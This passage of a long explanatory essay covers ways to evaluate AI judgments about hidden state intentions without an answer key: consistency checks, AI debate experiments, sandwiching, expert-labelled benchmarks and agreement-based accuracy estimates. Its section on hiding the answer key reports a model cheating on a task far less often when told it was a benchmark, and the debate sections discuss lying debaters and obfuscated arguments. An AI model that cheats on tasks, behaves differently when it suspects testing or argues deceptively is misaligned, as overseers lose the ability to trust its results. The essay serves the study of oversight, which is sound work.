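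Yuan and colleagues could reward accuracy because they knew how their training questions had turned out, but a developer who trains a model to judge hidden intentions doesn't have those answers. She can still reward consistency, but doing so didn't improve accuracy in this experiment. She would also lose a useful warning sign, because a model trained to avoid contradictions may be just as unreliable as before but no longer contradict itself.

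### Consistent and wrong

A judge can pass some checks without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and updating checks. Asking about attack, coercion and exercise separately would expose this forecaster, since the answers would add up to 150% instead of 100%. But a judge who gave each one third would pass that check too.

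A judge can also be extremely confident without contradicting itself. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are useless but perfectly consistent. Likewise, a judge who is 100% sure that every border crisis is an attempt at coercion will pass every check in the table, including the one for updating, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 100%.

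An evaluator would soon notice a judge who gave the same answer to every crisis, but a judge with a detailed, wrong theory is harder to recognise. Team B's account of Soviet aims was coherent, and someone who believed it could have answered hundreds of related questions without contradicting themselves. The evidence against it had to come from outside the account, after the Cold War.

Deception by the target doesn't have to cause contradictions either. Suppose State A leaks a false plan to send its troops home. A judge who trusts the leak may lower its probability of an attack by exactly as much as that trust warrants, and give the same answer however the evaluator words the question. A more suspicious judge may raise the probability instead and be equally consistent. Both have an arbitrage profit of zero, even if one puts the chance of an attack at 10% and the other at 60%.

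## Does adversarial debate help a judge who cannot check the answer?

When two consistent models disagree about State A, an evaluator could hold a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. Each system has a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out. In this section, "judge" means the person or model that decides the debate.

### The rules of the game

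*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer themselves. The basic version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, so neither gains by covering for the other.

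In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can decide, and she doesn't have to think of the passport or the express service herself.

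The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar can expect to lose, and honesty is the best way to win.

Debate can help such a judge in some idealised cases. Suppose Alice miscounts the prime numbers below a billion. Bob objects, so she has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must also be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players and enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in many board games.

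"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59% of the digits. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and they could choose misleading ones but couldn't fake any. The judge got 89% right when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

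Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In most experiments they assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. An analyst who asks a single chatbot about State A is in a similar position to the judge, except that she doesn't know how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Which claims could a judge check?

Suppose one debater argues that State A intends to attack and the other argues that it intends to coerce State B. The table shows part of an invented exchange.

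| For "attack" | For "coerce" | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite image dated 3 March shows a new field hospital near the border | An image from last March shows the same hospital, and no attack followed | Both images, if they come from a source neither debater can alter |
| The trains booked to take the troops home are a cover | State A has already paid for them | The payment, but not the reason for it |
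| The president has privately decided to seize a province | He wants only a trade deal and will go home if he gets one | Neither claim |

The reply about last year's image shows debate at its best, because the image makes the new hospital look less alarming and the judge might never have looked for it. But the debaters can't eventually reach a fact that settles what the president wants. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. Their proposal relies on debaters who know more than the judge, and in this exchange the debaters don't know what the president wants either.

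### Experiments with a hidden story

In the first successful experiments, debaters could reveal evidence to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters.

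| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Roughly a guess | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Roughly a guess | 80% | 78% |
| AI models judged by AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| AI models judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined consultancies in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. Debate did not help the judge when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023, partly because the model quoted little and repeated itself.

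Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is encouraging, since AI systems will probably become more persuasive whether or not anyone wants them to. But the result depended on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

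Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which involved a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but they acknowledge that this is a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the weaker judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when there was a hidden text, but helped little or not at all on mathematics, science and logic. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving the judge passages she hadn't read.

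Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a consultant just as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

### A critic worth listening to

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of that model, chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. This comparison is fairer than most because no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

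The researchers scored judges out of 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
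| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had heard. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

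A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of debate. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Debate mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong answers.

An evaluator of intention judgments could do this with little extra work by getting one independent critique of each judgment before accepting it. But when the critic objects to a judgment about what State A's president wants, the judge can verify only the critic's claims about the evidence. She can't work out for herself whether the objection is right, as she could with a puzzle.

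### Whose minds does debate change?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who begin with an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable.

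Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a three-round debate. One side cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debate included no verified quotations, so a judge had to decide from the arguments and what she already knew.

Each judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again, so the researchers could count changes in both directions. About half the people began with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table compares those who read a debate with those who questioned a consultant.

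| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41% | 51% |
| Right after | 58% | 49% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The debate group began with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve, and the difference between the groups' final accuracies could easily be chance. The rates at which people switched answers are more informative. People who began wrong corrected themselves about as often in both groups (35% and 41%), but among people who began right, 11% gave up the correct answer after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. Debate helped here mainly by protecting people from a persuasive case for the wrong answer. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

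AI judges responded differently. These are the results for some of them when the researchers gave them no opinion to start with.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. All the models except Gemma were still far more accurate than the people after debate, because they already knew many of the facts and had little to correct. When the researchers told models to hold a mistaken general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so these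 figures may partly measure how the models interpreted that instruction.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the experiments with hidden stories. Very weak judges may also be unable to follow strong debaters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two AI systems work through their disagreements instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this helped the weakest judges 6.3% more than debate did, but stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

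### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses obfuscated arguments, in which one of Alice's many steps is false and neither she nor Bob can work out which.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can know she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But finding a factor may be beyond any computer, so, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it, he can do no better than guess which range contains one. If he has to pick one range, he will probably pick one that Alice described correctly. Alice can make this argument without knowing where the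 flaw is.

Arguments about intentions can have the same weakness. A debater might infer an attack from 40 inconclusive signs. The opponent may suspect that together they are weaker evidence than the debater claims, perhaps because several come from the same railway clerk, but be unable to show which ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was overconfident in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this would need testing.

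Prover-estimator debate develops a similar idea mathematically. Bob gives a probability that each step is true, instead of having to name the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If he says 99% for each of the 100 steps, she can't exploit the false one, because she can't find it either. If the doubts are independent, those estimates give her conclusion only a 37% chance of being true. The proof concerns idealised debaters with limited computing power, and it requires an argument that divides into precise steps, which a case about a president's motives rarely does.

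A debater can also lie by changing its story according to which point its opponent attacks, like the liar in the digit game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a remedy that penalises a debater for contradicting itself. Like other consistency checks, it won't catch a debater with a coherent false account.

### Debating what a president wants

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that without the answer, researchers could see that a debate had changed someone's mind but not whether it had improved her judgment. Even the questions about stories were easier to settle than questions about governments. When a story was ambiguous, Michael and colleagues' judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had in mind, but no writer has chosen an answer to the question of what State A's president intends.

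Debate also assumes that the side defending the truth has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who believes a false answer isn't lying when it defends it, and may argue as well as an opponent who is right. This is likely to be common with hidden intentions, because two models can read the same file, sincerely reach opposite conclusions about the president, and both argue well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer on questions such as which immigration policy is better.

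A judge who can check less has to rely more on how convincing each side sounds. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed five questions on topics such as physics and probability with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advisers with a perfect record 67% of the time and advisers that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Each person had a single adviser, so the study was closer to consultancy than to debate, but a judge of hidden intentions would also have to decide without feedback.

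Training debaters could make debate more or less helpful to the judge. Carro and colleagues cite research by Kenton and others in which debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were graded. They also cite research by Wells and others in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved the judge's accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses. Because the problems were mathematical, the researchers could notice this by comparing the winning answers with the correct ones.

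How much a judge should learn from a debate's result depends on how often the side with the truth wins. Suppose she starts out 30% sure that State A intends to attack, and the debater arguing for "attack" wins. If the side with the truth wins 84% of the time, as in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, she should now be 69% sure. If it wins only 55% of the time, she should be 34% sure. Nobody knows which win rate is closer for debates about what presidents privately want.

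### Evidence nobody had looked for

A debate can bring out useful evidence even if the evaluator doesn't trust its verdict. A debater who needs to win has a reason to search the file for evidence against the other side. In analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst is also supposed to look for evidence on every hypothesis, but she may not want to find evidence against the one she favours. In 2002, a debater assigned to argue that Iraq had no banned weapons would have pressed the denials of Iraq's foreign minister and scientists. The judge might still have disbelieved them, but she would have had to explain why.

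Elasky and colleagues found that debates could even expose errors in an answer key. In debates about an existing set of programming problems, the critics found mismatches between the official tests and the written instructions that the benchmark's builders had missed.

Critics miss things too. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence in the story. A critic can also be one-sided, as Team B was, so an evaluator should commission a case for each hypothesis, not only for the one she thinks analysts have neglected. She can then list the factual claims that the judge can check, such as whether the same hospital stood near the border last March. If a claim is false, she should remove it and ask the judge for a new probability. If the judge relied on several of the removed claims but remains just as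 confident, something other than the evidence has persuaded her.

The debaters should also be free to argue that the evidence can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can show the ignorance is justified. For State A, a debater could argue that every sign fits both attack and coercion, and that the president may not have decided. Its opponent would have to produce a sign that fits only one of them. Irving and colleagues note that an evaluator could easily tell if debaters pleaded ignorance too often for debate to be useful. It is harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but didn't, unless its opponent can win by pointing that out.

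## How can a substitute measure itself be tested?

Forecasts, peer scores, consistency checks and debates all substitute for an answer key. Before relying on one of them, an evaluator needs to know how often it favours the better judgment. She can test this only on cases with known answers, so she then has to argue that the result carries over to the cases without them, where she needs the substitute.

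### Hiding the key

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether debate picks out the better of two judgments about a state's intentions. She collects 100 cases whose answers can be checked, either because the goals were planted or because files have been newly opened. She gets two judgments on each case and holds the debates before looking at the answers. If debate favoured the more accurate judgment in 70 cases, its success rate on cases of this kind is probably between 60% and 80%.

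The test works only if the models treat these cases like any others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A deception detector could therefore do well on labelled tests of a model like Fable 5.2 without having been tested on much of the model's ordinary behaviour.

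Researchers can also withhold the answer key to test a whole method of supervising AI. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who can't do the task reliably alone, use the model and a method such as debate to reach answers they trust. Experts don't help them and only grade the results at the end. If the non-experts do well, and can tell when they have done well, the method may also work on tasks that no expert can grade.

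*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used an existing answer key instead of experts. People chatted with a language model while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes they had.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
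| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they could not reliably tell when they were right. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Participants also found the model more useful for facts than for interpretation. For example, it tended to invent things when they asked what a story's message was.

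The researchers left out one of the five participants on each task because that person did better alone than the model. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but leaving out the best performers makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody can do for State A's intentions.

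Later research has used stricter comparisons. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who can't fully specify the software they want, and measures success by how close their supervision comes to an expert's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was hard to help people judge answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right.

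### When the key is expert opinion

Sometimes the best available answer key is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is marked correct if it prefers the one the researcher preferred.

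The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, only about two standard errors better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% for human experts by comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared one researcher's score for the first with another's for the second.

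The 77% figure applies only to fairly clear cases. Before filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, and discussion alone did not help (49%). But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, agreement was 68%. The benchmark kept only these confident judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. An evaluator who built an answer key for border crises this way would learn little about how the model handles close cases.

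In 21% of the disagreements, the researchers gave different weights to a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty, so there was no obvious right answer. Misreading, which discussion can fix, accounted for 17%.

A low score on such a benchmark can have causes other than poor judgment. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original prompt, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable used little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

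*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored a related skill by results instead of opinions. Models designed experiments for fixed research problems, and another AI agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, using computing power for experiments an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. This doesn't conflict with the TASTE results, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in TASTE and designing experiments differs from choosing between proposals. But a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them.

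An evaluator with two possible answer keys can at least see how much the results depend on which one is used. *SoundnessBench* (2026) grades the same model answers twice, once against labels derived from a machine-learning conference and once against the judgments of experts who see only the proposals.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Judges who are usually right will usually agree, so statisticians can work backwards from agreement to accuracy without any key. Suppose three judges say whether a state intends to attack in each of several hundred crises. Assume that each judge is right with the same probability a, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

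agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If each pair of judges agrees 68% of the time, each judge may be right 80% of the time, since both would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. But judges who are right only 20% of the time would agree equally often. The evaluator needs other evidence to choose 80%, such as a few cases with known answers. A judge who is right only 20% of the time would get at least eight of ten such cases right less than once in 10,000 tries.

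With three judges, we can also drop the assumption that all are equally accurate. A judge's edge is 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two judges, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their edges. If Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cara 66%, and Ben and Cara 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of Ann's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara.

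In 2007 the statistician Bruce Spencer used this idea to study juries. In a set of American criminal trials, judge and jury agreed on the verdict 77% of the time, and Spencer estimated that juries were right in at most 87% of cases. He expected the 87% figure to be too high, because a judge and jury who hear the same evidence can make the same mistake.

The experts in TASTE also agreed with each other 77% of the time. If their errors were independent and they were equally accurate, they too would be right 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% agreement with them would imply that it was right on 64% of pairs. But the experts came from only two organisations, and some of their disagreements were about values, so these estimates may mean little.

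Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as an example.

1. Take the majority's answer as provisionally correct in each case.
2. Estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error.
3. Give more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

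A year later, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease, by using both tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. This could help a chatbot developer who doesn't know how many users have hostile intentions. She would run two detectors on two groups of users, such as those who arrive from a locksmiths' website and everyone else. The results would give her six independent frequencies, enough to estimate six unknowns: each detector's rate of misses and of false alarms, and the share of hostile users in each group. The method requires that the two detectors make unrelated errors and that each detector have the same error rates in both groups. The second condition would fail if thieves who came from the locksmiths' website had learned to sound like locksmiths, making them harder to detect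 than hostile users in the other group.

People who can't identify the right answer may still rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments from narrow specialists to estimate how well AI systems perform. For example, a railway expert might rule out that State A is conducting an exercise without knowing whether it means to attack or coerce. Suppose that in many crises specialists correctly rule out one of the two wrong answers, chosen at random. A model with accuracy a will then choose the excluded answer (1 − a)/2 of the time, so if it does so in 15% of cases, its accuracy is 70%. Real specialists would probably exclude the wrong answer that is easier to rule out, which would make the model look better than it is.

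### How shared errors spoil the estimate

If the errors of equally accurate judges have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

The table shows how accurate judges who agree 68% of the time would then be.

| Correlation of errors | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.36 | 50% |

Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, two judges who were each right only half the time would agree in 69.5% of cases, more often than the judges in the example.

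Deception by the target can have the same effect. Suppose a false leak fools all three judges in 20% of crises, and in the rest each judge is independently right 72% of the time. Each pair will again agree 68% of the time, but each judge will be right in only 58% of all crises. Adding two more judges like these would barely help the evaluator notice. All five would agree in 36% of crises, compared with the 33% she would expect from independent judges with 80% accuracy. She would need hundreds of crises to be confident of the difference.

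Judges' errors can be correlated even when nobody is deceiving them, because some questions are harder than others. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini classified how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. Each matched about 82% of 320 human labels. Both did worst on the category where the two human annotators agreed least.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes some sensible precautions. Its two main judges, both Claude models, chose the same label for 81% of 51,279 messages. When people checked 40 messages, they chose the judges' final label for 33. The researchers also worried that Claude judges might favour Claude models, so they assembled a panel of other developers' models. They selected this panel for its agreement with people rather than with the Claude judges.

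The assumption that a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case can fail badly too. In *SoundnessBench*, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 100% of the research proposals that experts judged sound but only 5.4% of those they judged unsound. If half the proposals were sound, its accuracy would be 53%, but two such judges with independent errors would agree 95% of the time, and the simple formula would give 97% as their accuracy. With a more aggressive prompt, the model recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones.

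### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that gives a result sooner than the outcome they care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Suppressing the beats with these drugs made death more likely. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

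In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition for a surrogate. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Patients with the same surrogate result should have the same chance of survival, whichever treatment they received. The number of extra heartbeats failed this test as a surrogate, because among patients with equally few extra beats, those who had taken the heart drugs were more likely to die.

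When Prentice's test is applied to an AI judge, the treatment is whatever the developer changes, such as the prompt or the training. More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but when Yuan and colleagues added a reward for consistency, the forecasts did not become more accurate. A model trained to be consistent may therefore be less accurate than an equally consistent model without that training. In that case, consistency would fail the test.

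Statisticians also compare the results of many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the real outcome most. An evaluator could do this by making 20 changes to a judge and recording how each affects the substitute measure and the Brier score on cases where the truth is known. If the two improve together, she has a reason to use the measure when choosing between similar changes. She should be more careful about training a model directly on the measure, because the measure can then improve without the Brier score improving. For example, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses how quickly a paper gains citations as a proxy for the value of the research. A model trained to pick projects that will be cited quickly might just learn which topics are fashionable.

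### Cases that never resolve

Courts learn whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge releases him. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. Earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes, and those cases may differ from the rest. Judging intentions involves a similar problem, because a government that hides its aims well is less likely to be found out.

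Suppose the truth eventually emerges in 300 of 1,000 crises, and an AI model was right about 80% of them. If it was right about only 55% of the other 700, its overall accuracy is 62.5%, but the evaluator sees only the 80%. Without any assumption about the other 700, she can conclude only that its overall accuracy is between 24% and 94%.

Substitute measures can fail in the same way. Disagreement among AI judges may be a good warning sign in resolved cases, where the evidence was merely confusing, but may not help when a government has fooled all the judges. Differences between the test cases and the cases of interest can also make a measure look worse than it is. Smith and colleagues note that a detector that caught every case of strategic deception might still miss reflexive deception, so it could fail a test made up of simple examples.

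To look for signs of this problem, the evaluator can sort the resolved cases by how long they took to resolve. If a measure works well on cases resolved within a year, less well after ten years and poorly after thirty, she should expect little from it on cases that never resolve. It would be more reassuring if the measure worked about equally well however long cases took, though cases that never resolve could still be different.

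Developers can avoid part of the problem because they decide which models to investigate. If they investigate only the models that a detector flags, they will discover its false alarms but not the deceptive models it misses. They should also investigate a random sample of unflagged models.

### A plan for the border

Suppose an evaluator has to assess the AI model's judgment about State A's troops (30% attack, 50% coercion, 20% exercise). Before anything else happens, she should save and date:

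- the evidence the model received, the exact questions and the model's version
- its probabilities when asked about each intention separately and about all of them together, with "undecided" and "none of these" among the options
- an event that would distinguish each pair of intentions, such as a withdrawal after State B makes concessions
- the model's direct forecasts of those events, and her own estimates of how likely each event is under each intention
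- the results that would lower her trust in the model

The last item stops her from dismissing an awkward result afterwards. The thresholds below are only examples, and she should adjust them using known cases.

| Measure | What she does | What would lower her trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Mixes 100 realistic crises with known goals into the model's ordinary work | Its Brier score is no better than that of someone who always gives the usual frequencies |
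| Changed evidence | Removes the report of blood supplies, then separately adds a remark about coffee | The blood makes no difference, or the coffee moves an estimate by more than 5 points |
| Consistency | Asks related questions in separate sessions | The arbitrage profit is above 0.05 |
| Forecasts | Compares direct forecasts with those derived from the model's stated intentions, over many crises | The derived forecasts are consistently worse |
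| Critique | Has another model attack the judgment, then checks the disputed facts | An important claim proves false, but the model's probabilities stay the same |
| Better-informed judge | Gives an analyst reliable evidence that the model hasn't seen, over many crises | The analyst's estimates are usually closer to the usual frequencies than to the model's |

The planted cases deserve the most weight because they are the only test that compares the model's judgments with known intentions. If the derived forecasts are inaccurate, she should check her own estimates of how coercers behave before blaming the model.

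To decide how far a failure should lower her trust, she can run the same checks on past judgments whose answers she knows. Suppose 60% of the bad judgments fail a certain check and 20% of the good ones do. If she was 70% confident in the judgment about State A, a failure should reduce that to 44% (0.7 × 0.2 divided by 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), and a pass should raise it to 82%. She can multiply the effects of several checks only if they fail for unrelated reasons.

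She should then repeat the calculation with rates that might apply when the target is hiding its intentions well. If good and bad judgments fail the check equally often in such cases, the result should not change her 70% estimate.
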